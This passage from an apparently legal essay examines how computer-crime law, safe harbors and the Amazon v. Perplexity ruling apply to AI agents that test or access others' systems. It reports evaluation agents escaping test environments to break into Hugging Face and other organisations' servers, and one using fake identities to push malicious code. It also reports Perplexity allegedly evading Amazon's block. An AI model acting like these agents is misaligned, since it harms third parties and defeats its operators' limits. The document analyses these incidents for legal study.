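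Mondaq points out that the policy has no effect on civil CFAA claims, so McKinsey could sue over a test that federal prosecutors had declined to charge. It could also sue for breach of contract if CodeWall had agreed to its terms. Contract law was the legal risk that researchers mentioned most often to Pisaniello and colleagues, ahead of the CFAA.

States have their own computer crime laws, and the federal policy doesn't bind state prosecutors either. In October 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website. The local prosecutor declined to bring charges about four months later.

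### Protection from a statute

Unlike prosecutors' instructions, a statute can bind courts. The existing and proposed rules differ mainly in whether a tester still needs the owner's permission.

| Rule | Does the tester need the owner's permission? | What the tester gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US copyright exemption | Yes, to test someone else's live system | No DMCA liability for bypassing protections, but the CFAA still applies |
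| Belgium's 2024 cybersecurity law | No | The access is not a criminal offense |
| Portugal's 2025 cybercrime amendment | No | The access is not punishable |
| Latvia's July 2026 draft | No, for the organizations it covers | Permission to test, but with no change to the criminal code |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Yes | No special protection for research |

The US copyright exemption has the force of law, but whether it covers a test like CodeWall's still depends on the owner's policy. The tester needs either a lawfully acquired device or authorization from the computer's owner or operator. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that for software that runs on a website, authorized access to the site is enough. The exemption is much more useful to someone who buys a router and has an agent look for flaws in its software at home.

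The exemption has grown since 2015, when it covered only consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices. The Copyright Office dropped that limit in 2018. Until 2021, a tester lost the exemption by breaking any other law, so a minor breach of an obscure foreign rule could also create DMCA liability. The Justice Department's computer crime section defended that condition in 2018, partly because it feared that researchers would think they were exempt from the CFAA too. In 2021 it accepted that an explicit warning would be enough, and the Copyright Office replaced the condition with such a warning.

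The Librarian of Congress has to renew the exemption every three years. In August 2026, Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that companies still use the threat of lawsuits to silence good-faith researchers. On October 28, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption therefore looks safe until October 2030, although the Librarian still has to adopt it.

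Belgium has gone further, introducing a safe harbor in 2023 and keeping it in its law of April 26, 2024, which implements the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. A person or company may look for flaws in systems in Belgium without the owner's consent if they have no fraudulent or harmful intent and do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw. They must send a first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the center's agreement before publishing.

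These conditions would have suited CodeWall better than BCG's terms, but CodeWall probably would not have met them all. Its email to McKinsey the next day may have met the first deadline. But reading employees' search histories seems to go beyond what was needed to verify a flaw, and McKinsey's approval of the blog post would not have replaced the center's. The deadlines could also be hard to meet for anyone running an agent against hundreds of systems, because someone has to review and report what it finds overnight.

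Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025 through Decree-Law 125/2025, with stricter rules about money and methods. Testers may not seek any economic gain beyond their normal professional pay, a rule that a startup may violate if it breaks into famous companies to attract customers. The law also rules out phishing and other social engineering, password theft and denial-of-service attacks. An operator can turn this list into technical limits much more easily than it can teach an agent what is "proportionate." People could still dispute whether some acts are on the list, such as whether CodeWall's agent stole the password that Bain's website served to every visitor.

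In Britain, where CodeWall is based, the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act is trying to get into a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized, meaning that nobody entitled to control the access has consented to it. A disclosure policy can presumably supply that consent, so CodeWall's position depends on McKinsey's wording there much as it does in the United States. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers. The following July, Pisaniello and colleagues still counted the act among the overbroad laws that appear to cover much good-faith research. Even with a good defense, a tester might have to prove it after being charged, whereas under the Belgian approach there is no offense.

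National safe harbors are also of little help when an agent crosses borders. If an agent follows a link from a server in Lisbon to one in London, its operator may lose the safe harbor's protection without the agent or the operator noticing.

### Good intentions or harmless results

Belgian and Portuguese law covers both a tester's purpose and their conduct, but Latvia's draft is different. On July 29, 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on letting people test the systems of essential and important service providers and critical infrastructure operators. According to *Policy Pulse*, testers could access only the data needed to find a flaw, and could not put a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its data or operations. The ministry's explanatory notes say an organization could not use its own program terms to narrow these rights, so an agent would have one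 set of rules instead of hundreds.

The proposed rule has no test of intent. The ministry mentions good faith in its notes, but it also puts responsibility on the tester, forbids any action the tester isn't certain is safe, and forbids using a flaw to verify its impact. Although CodeWall's agent caused no known outage, CodeWall would probably fail these conditions because the agent read employees' records and then measured how far the flaw reached.

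The ministry reasons that access within the rules would not be a crime, but its notes do not bind a court. Latvian researchers have some reason to worry about that, because in June police opened a criminal case against security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analyzed a breach at Latvijas Valsts meži, the state forestry company.

disclose.io, which publishes *Policy Pulse*, thinks that Latvia has made the wrong choice. A careful researcher could follow the rules and still lose protection because a fragile server crashed. In its view, protection should depend on intent and conduct, which researchers control, rather than on outcomes, which nobody fully controls. It proposes adding an intent requirement and treating harm as a presumption against the tester, which the tester could rebut. The draft is not quite as focused on results as this suggests, since a reckless command can "endanger"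 a system even if it happens to do no damage. But the criticism of its general approach is fair.

The disclose.io argument is probably right for people who test by hand, but it is much weaker for AI agents, because the operator does not directly control the agent's conduct either. A human tester's good intentions affect every step, whereas an agent's operator puts them into a prompt and some settings, and the agent may then do things the operator would never have done. Nearly every operator can honestly claim to have meant well, which tells the owner little about what happened on its server. A log shows what the agent did and what it affected, without anyone having to infer the software's intent.

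An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, shows that neither test is enough alone. Over four days in July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a real maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The institute did not intend to attack anyone, so it would pass an intent test. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, so it might also pass a test of actual harm, but it would violate a rule like Portugal's ban on social engineering.

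Outcome tests also become harsher as an operator tests more servers. Suppose one server in a thousand crashes in response to a request that any competent tester would consider safe. Someone who tests ten servers has about a 1% chance of causing a crash, but someone whose agent tests 2,000 has about an 86% chance. The second operator could be just as careful and would still probably lose protection somewhere. It seems reasonable to make that operator pay for the repairs, but not to treat an unforeseeable crash as a crime.

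If a legislature had to choose between an outcome test and an intent test, an outcome test would suit an agent's acts better, because it gives the operator a reason to control the agent as well as to mean well. disclose.io's compromise would be better still if it were adapted for AI agents. An operator whose agent causes harm should have to rebut the presumption with evidence of limits set before the launch, such as blocked commands and a reliable way to stop the agent. The law would still need an intent requirement to cover an extortionist whose agent finds a flaw without disturbing anything.

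## Amazon v. Perplexity and whose access it is when an agent acts

Disclosure policies and safe harbors protect the person or company that accesses a computer, so it matters who that is. At McKinsey it was clearly CodeWall, which built and launched the agent. More often, a person runs an agent that a company built, and the system owner may welcome the person but not the company. That was the situation in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. The judges concluded that the shopper who used the agent had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the agent's developer probably had not.

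### How Comet shops, and why Amazon objected

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, Comet runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. In EFF's example, a user asks for the best price on a 24-pack of toilet paper and, if satisfied, has the browser order it. On Amazon, the Assistant worked inside the shopper's password-protected account.

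The appeal turned on which computer talks to which. Judge Milan D. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes a cycle that runs roughly like this:

1. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
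4. The Assistant follows them, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore see the shopper's account pages and direct what happens on them, but only the shopper's computer contacts Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. It repeated this after the launch. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic." Amazon put up a technical block on August 19, 2025, and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon complained to Srinivas twice in September, sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31 and sued on November 4.

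Much of the dispute was about disclosure. A browser sends each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would tell Amazon when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted such a string partly to block the Assistant, so Perplexity could hardly have complied without losing the Assistant's access to the store. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after the August block.

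In its letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet did not let customers add items to existing deliveries, and that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity argued that Amazon really feared losing advertising exposure (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Both motives are plausible, since Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. But the CFAA does not require an owner to have a good reason for keeping someone out.

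### The customer's permission and Amazon's

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. In a short order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." Her reasoning follows *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook's letter overrode its users' consent. Under that reasoning, a customer's permission to use her account does not oblige Amazon to let Perplexity onto its servers.

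Chesney also found that Amazon had met the $5,000 loss requirement, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. She had indicated at the hearing that the case was close. Perplexity asked her to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's own market valuation, as PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports. She refused but gave Perplexity a week to go to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

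There is a good argument for requiring Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The customer does not own the server or the other accounts on it, and she cannot easily judge whether an agent's developer stores passwords safely. If the agent places fraudulent or mistaken orders, Amazon may have to handle the refunds.

The argument for the customer is that the Assistant did nothing she could not have done herself. It viewed pages and bought products that Amazon was willing to offer her. If she had dictated the same clicks to her brother at her laptop, few people would call him a hacker. A site owner who can veto a customer's tools can also block a price comparison that would send her to a competitor.

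Stockopedia reports that at the June argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy." If Perplexity enters with the customer's key, it needs Amazon's permission. If the customer enters herself and uses Perplexity as a tool, like a shopping list, Perplexity never enters and needs no permission. The Ninth Circuit adopted something close to the second view, which let it avoid deciding whose permission prevails.

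### Why the Ninth Circuit said the user had entered

The panel began with the word "access," which *Van Buren* treats as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and in federal criminal law that word covers people and companies, but not software. Smith wrote that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

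That conclusion alone does not help Perplexity. It rules out the Assistant as the trespasser, but the trespasser could still be the shopper or Perplexity, because a company is a legal person and can use a tool to break into a computer. The panel still had to decide who was using the Assistant. It concluded that the shopper was, and that Perplexity did not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

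Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click, and quoted Perplexity's own statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper." The panel did not fully accept either comparison. It relied on EFF's brief for its account of the technology. According to that brief, Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's.

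The precedents did not fit well either. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found no CFAA liability for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users, but the panel conceded that the Assistant seems to do more than collect data passively. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* mainly on the ground that the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had considered only authorization. That distinction is rather thin, since the earlier opinion plainly describes Power as accessing Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* distinguishes the case on the firmer ground that Power's own systems sent messages to Facebook without going through a user's machine.

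The panel also found support in the rule of lenity, which applies to the CFAA even in a civil suit. Under Amazon's theory, a shopper who used the Assistant might have aided a federal crime or conspired to commit one, and the panel thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

The panel also rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law, but its reasoning there is weaker. That law covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's instructions arguably cause access. Smith answered briefly that the inquiry still concerns the person who accesses or causes the access, and that this person was the user, but more than one person can cause the same access.

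The indirect route through the shopper's computer cannot be the whole explanation either. Suppose a criminal hijacks a stranger's laptop and uses it to send commands to a bank. The criminal's machine never contacts the bank, but we would still say that the criminal broke in, not the laptop's owner. Comet is different because the shopper asked for what the Assistant did. The ruling is most convincing if it depends on both the fact that the shopper directed the task and the fact that her computer made the connection.

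The panel lifted the injunction because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

### What the panel left undecided

The panel decided the case on access, so it did not rule on authorization or review Chesney's view that a customer's permission cannot replace Amazon's. Another judge could still apply that view to a company that does gain access. The panel also did not consider whether the cost of blocking an agent counts as loss. It expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort and whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself accesses Amazon's servers. In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

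Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's fact-finding and had refused to follow *Power Ventures*, according to MLex (2026). It also warned that owners were losing control over the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their secure systems. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place.

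On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. That accusation could also matter for the CFAA, because the panel limited its ruling to the record it had. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers contact the store directly, the ruling would lose its main factual support.

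### Who gained from the ruling, and where it leaves shoppers

EFF praised the decision as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the statute. It had earlier blamed Chesney's ruling on her reliance on *Power Ventures*, which it considers misguided. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute had also urged the panel to reject Amazon's reading.

These groups got the result they wanted, but the ruling does little to establish the principle they wanted. A newsroom that studies a platform by running an automated tool on its own computers is the user, so under this ruling the newsroom is accessing the platform. A decision about developers doesn't help it, and it still has to rely on *hiQ* and *Van Buren*.

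Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he welcomes the reversal because it replaces a bad precedent with a better one. But he acknowledges that the panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*, which some had hoped it would do, and that Perplexity may still face other claims.

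Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's piece, added more doubtful comments about where the reasoning leads. He compares the case to *Cablevision*, in which a court held that customers of a remote video recording service, not the company running it, made the copies because they pressed the button. He contrasts it with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG over software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. He asks whether the Ninth Circuit's logic would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers.

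He then asks what happens to Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. The panel worried that Amazon's theory could make shoppers accomplices to Perplexity's trespass. But on the panel's own theory, the shopper is the one who accesses the computer, so she would be the main offender if that access were unauthorized. The panel clearly did not expect that outcome, but it did not hold that her access was authorized, which would have ruled it out.

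In practice, the shopper's risk under the CFAA seems low. She has her own account, and in the Ninth Circuit breaching a website's terms does not by itself make access unauthorized. Amazon would also struggle to show that a single order had cost it $5,000.

Amazon's next dispute shows how her position could get worse. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see people's passwords. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate," as delivery apps do with restaurants.

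People who had sent Muse to shop saw a popup stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Like Facebook's letter to Power, this is much more direct notice than a page of terms that few people read. But the popup is directed at the agent, and the customer's account stays open. If the agent is only a tool, Amazon is telling her how she may use access she already has. *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat that sort of rule as a denial of access. A customer who ignores the popup may well be breaking her contract, but she probably isn't hacking. Amazon would have a much stronger case if it closed her account and she had an agent open another in a false name.

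Goldman does not think there is an easy answer. If websites can easily turn their wishes into legal barriers, ordinary people could face liability for visiting a site when they never thought to check whether they were allowed. Yet Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and site owners need some power to exclude visitors so they can stop hostile attacks.

### From a named shop to a kind of target

A Comet shopper names the shop and the task, while CodeWall's founder named only a kind of target. Cases between these two vary widely in how accurately "the user accessed it" describes them.

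Suppose first that a shopper asks Comet for the cheapest toilet paper anywhere, and the Assistant chooses the store. The shopper no longer picks the computer her browser contacts, but the connection still runs through her machine and she asked for a search of shops, so it is still natural to call the access hers. The store's public pages are open to everyone anyway. Calling the access hers becomes strained only if the Assistant does something outside her request, such as logging in to an account she had forgotten about.

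Now suppose she gives the same request to an agent that runs on its developer's servers and shops overnight with her saved password. She has decided as much as before, but the developer's computers now contact Amazon's. These facts are close to *Power Ventures*, and Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. A court could find that both she and the developer accessed the store. The developer would then need Amazon's permission, and Chesney's reasoning would apply in full.

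The last case is a hosted hacking agent. A customer rents it and asks it to find flaws at consulting firms that have disclosure policies. The agent, running on the developer's servers, picks a firm, finds a way into its database and reads the records. The customer has contributed one sentence and may not know the firm's name until the report arrives. If only the customer counted as accessing the database, a company could sell break-ins while its customers took all the risk under the CFAA. It would be more accurate to say that the developer accessed it, through a tool it controlled, and that the customer may be an accomplice. These roles are the reverse of the ones that worried the panel in Comet's case.

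Goldman expects courts to look closely at what developers do for their users, and to hold a developer responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line." Who chooses the target and method should count heavily in drawing that line. If the data's route settled the question, the hacking company could avoid responsibility by sending its commands through a small program on the customer's laptop, even though the same party would still be making the decisions.

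None of this gives CodeWall a defense for the McKinsey break-in. The ruling protected Perplexity because the court could attribute the access to a separate user. CodeWall both developed and operated its agent, so if the agent is a tool, CodeWall was its only user. CodeWall can still dispute whether it intended to enter McKinsey's computers in particular, but that wouldn't change who entered them.

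### Policies that admit only certain people

If a policy authorizes the general public, as US federal agencies' policies must, an agent's access within the policy's scope is authorized whether it counts as the operator's or the developer's, because both are members of the public. The distinction matters only if the agent goes outside that scope and someone has to be held responsible.

A private bug bounty is different. Suppose a bank invites twenty named researchers to test its payment system, and one of them uses an AI agent from a company the bank has never heard of. If the agent runs on her laptop and follows her directions, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that only she accesses the system, so her invitation is enough if the rules allow automated tools. If the agent runs on the developer's servers and chooses its own attacks, the developer may also be accessing the system, without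 an invitation. Under the reasoning of *Power Ventures*, she cannot extend her invitation to the developer once the bank has objected. Even before then, the bank has a good argument that an invitation to twenty named people did not cover a company.

An operator also can't rely on permission that a system owner gave to the agent's developer. If the bank had invited the AI company instead, a stranger who bought the company's agent would still be uninvited.

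A policy that admits "human researchers only" may not keep AI agents out, because if an agent is a tool, the visitor is the human who sent it, and that human qualifies. An owner who wants to exclude agents would do better to forbid the method directly, as Pfizer does with automated testing, and to state that testing by that method is not authorized. Even then, the agent's operator could argue that using a forbidden tool on a permitted system violates a condition of the policy but doesn't make the access unauthorized. A bank that wants to allow some agents can avoid most of these arguments by stating whether an invited researcher may use an agent that runs on another company's servers.

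## Criminal intent when nobody chose the act

The CFAA's basic trespass offense covers only someone who accesses a computer intentionally, so identifying whose access it was is not enough to establish the offense. An AI agent can put that person's intent in doubt in two ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems although nobody at OpenAI had wanted them to. CodeWall did want its agent to get into McKinsey's systems, and says that it had permission. If it was wrong about that, its defense would be that it made an honest mistake. Most of the 2026 commentary is about cases like OpenAI's, but anyone who relies on a disclosure policy is more likely to end up in a case like CodeWall's.

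### The student who meant to get in

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) onto the internet. According to Harvard Law School, it infected an estimated 10% of the computers then connected. Morris later told prosecutors that he had meant to probe the network's security, not to harm it. He had tried to stop copies from piling up on the same machine, but he misjudged how fast the worm would spread, and computers at universities and military sites crashed.

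The CFAA then punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage too. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed and upheld his conviction. It read "intentionally" as applying only to the access. Morris had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, so it was no defense that he hadn't intended the damage. He received probation, community service and a fine.

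The court's account of the statute's history is less helpful to prosecutors. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, partly to avoid prosecuting people who accidentally access someone else's files. According to the Senate report, the new word would focus prosecutions on those who show "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization." Under *Morris*, people can therefore easily be convicted for damage they didn't intend, but only if they intended to enter without authorization.

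Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case in support of liability for AI agents because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. The comparison works well when an operator lets the agent choose the target. Morris did not pick the individual computers his worm reached and could not have listed them. An operator who tells an agent to break into any large firm with a disclosure policy is in much the same position, and can't escape liability by pointing out that the software suggested McKinsey.

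Relying on *Morris* to establish intent works badly when the operator's goal does not involve breaking in. Morris wrote his worm to enter other machines, and only the speed at which it did so surprised him. If an operator asks an agent for a list of sales leads and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get one, the operator is surprised by the break-in itself, so *Morris* does not supply the missing intent.

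The agent's choice of method can fall anywhere between these cases. An operator who launches a hacking agent against a company presumably wants it to use whatever works, so it makes little difference if the operator expected it to exploit a software flaw and it instead used a password it found. But if the operator had blocked the agent from using found passwords and it got around the block, the operator could plausibly say that they intended the test but not that login.

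### The intrusions of 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack. The legal question is whether a company intends a break-in that its agents chose as a means to a goal the company had set.

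OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic found that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected. This raises the question of whether anyone can intend to enter a stranger's computer while believing it is part of an exercise. If Anthropic's staff really believed that the models could not reach any outside computer, they have a better defense than OpenAI's staff. Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents, according to the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

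The UK AI Security Institute recorded 10 incidents in 122 evaluation runs, a failure rate of about 8%. Knowing that rate makes it harder to call the next failure a surprise. If every run carried the same 8% risk, anyone who repeated all 122 without changes would have a better than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one incident. Criminal law often treats someone who is practically certain of a result as knowing that it will happen. However, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American civil law, cautions against applying that idea to statistical predictions about unidentified victims, because a company that builds skyscrapers would then be treated as intending every accident it could forecast.

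The institute's figure is also weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, points out that the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents all happened in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. It also warns against treating them as one event, since different controls failed in each.

In the fourth case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The date matters because a court would have to ask what OpenAI knew while the agent was running, not what the public knew when the news came out. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) places the breach around September, which would mean OpenAI already had the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates it to June, which would put it before the Hugging Face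 break-in, and says the government learned of it only in September.

Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the OpenAI breaches by October 13, according to Mills. California has since filed a civil suit against OpenAI.

### Is there anyone to charge?

Laurie Voss, a software developer who says he is not a lawyer, argues in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) that there was no criminal intent. He observes that the statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The model is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI intended to go near Hugging Face. He writes that even the versions of the offense that deal with carelessness require intentional access first. He overlooks Section 1030(a)(5)(A), which covers knowingly transmitting a command and does not mention access. But that offense requires intentional damage, so it is no easier to prove here.

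Several lawyers agree with his conclusion. Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the Justice Department's policy on security research, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, a survey of expert opinion for CyberScoop. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies." In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) makes the broader point that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

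Voss dislikes this implication. He thinks that if he told a bot to make as much money as possible and it robbed a bank, a crime must have taken place. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, similarly told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

That comparison is effective, but it replaces the models with employees, who can form the criminal intent that is otherwise missing. American law often attributes an employee's intent to the employer if the employee was doing the job and meant to benefit the company. Voss cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor, for the objection that models are neither people nor employees. Even if courts treated the models as employees, OpenAI could say that they had used means it had forbidden. That defense might fail, since a company can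 be criminally liable for an employee who disobeyed instructions.

Above the Law, a legal news site, argues instead that the models were clearly trying to enter Hugging Face's systems, and that this purpose is what matters under the statute. It draws on *The Phantom Agent*, a paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose, in Voss's summary, that the law should attribute an AI system's acts to the humans behind it. They argue that courts have always assigned intent to people as a way of deciding who is responsible, rather than simply discovering it in someone's head. Their proposal would solve the problem of intent, but in a criminal case it would convict someone on the basis of a purpose that no human had. It also fits poorly with the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is "a tool, not a person," which the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) takes to mean that "you might" violate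 hacking law but the agent can't.

### Recklessness, and what a company already knew

Some prosecutors might instead argue that OpenAI was reckless. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible when a company gives a capable model hacking tasks, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

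The evidence of recklessness is fairly good. Voss points to a May paper by researchers from OpenAI and other institutions on ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using. In one experiment, an earlier OpenAI model succeeded at 210 tasks, but 90 of those did not count because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI's normal safety filters, when turned on, blocked every attempt to exploit a flaw. OpenAI therefore knew that its models looked for unplanned routes and that its filters worked, and it ran the July test with reduced safeguards anyway. Still, using the wrong flaw inside a test is very different from attacking another company. OpenAI's defenders compare the test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which is sensible if the track is closed, and OpenAI had tried to contain the test.

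But a charge based on recklessness still requires intentional access. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies only to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and, by doing so, "recklessly causes damage." The word "recklessly" applies only to the damage. If nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers, the case fails regardless of how the damage was caused.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a Georgia court let a CFAA claim go ahead against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. That case has the same limitation as *Morris*, because Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, even if it did not mean to damage them.

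The recklessness theory is more useful against an operator like CodeWall, because CodeWall intended the access. If CodeWall had lacked permission and its agent had corrupted Lilli's system prompts while testing a flaw, prosecutors could argue that it was reckless to launch the agent without anything to stop it from making changes. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document the risks they considered and the safeguards they relied on. This is sensible, but a record that lists a risk and no safeguard against it would help the prosecution.

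A different argument is that companies can no longer claim to be surprised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company could say it did not know its agents could act this way. After several incidents, he thinks, another one is "at a minimum knowing." *Autonomous Hacking*, an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), makes the point more cautiously. It says that intent would be difficult to prove when an agent's conduct was truly unforeseen, but that ignored warnings, disabled controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis.

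Kajunju is right that later companies will find it harder to plead ignorance, but he goes too far if he means that this satisfies the CFAA's intent requirement. A company that knows agents sometimes break out knows only that there is a risk. If it takes serious steps to prevent a breakout, it does not intend one, and Congress chose "intentionally" over "knowingly" in 1986. Earlier incidents are better evidence of recklessness, which matters under (a)(5)(B) only once the prosecution has proved intentional access.

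One clear exception is when staff learn that an agent is inside a stranger's system and let it continue. From then on they have chosen the access, whatever they intended at launch. An operator who never checks the logs avoids finding out, but may be accused of willful blindness.

Federal officials do not seem eager to test these theories. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act." Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

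### When the operator thought it had permission

An operator who directs a hacking agent at a company under a disclosure policy can't call the access an accident, but can claim to have believed that the owner agreed to it. The Justice Department's charging policy gives that belief some weight by requiring proof that the defendant knew why the access was unauthorized. The policy does not bind courts, but the statute supports a similar rule, since "intentionally" comes just before "accesses a computer without authorization" and can naturally be read to modify the whole phrase.

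The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned doctors accused of prescribing drugs in ways the law did not authorize, also helps. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorized. An honest mistake could therefore be a defense even if unreasonable, although the more unreasonable the belief, the less likely a jury is to think the doctor held it. The drug statute is worded differently, but the Court reasoned that authorization separates useful conduct from crime, and that reasoning applies equally well to security testing.

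How much this helps an operator depends on how the mistake came about.

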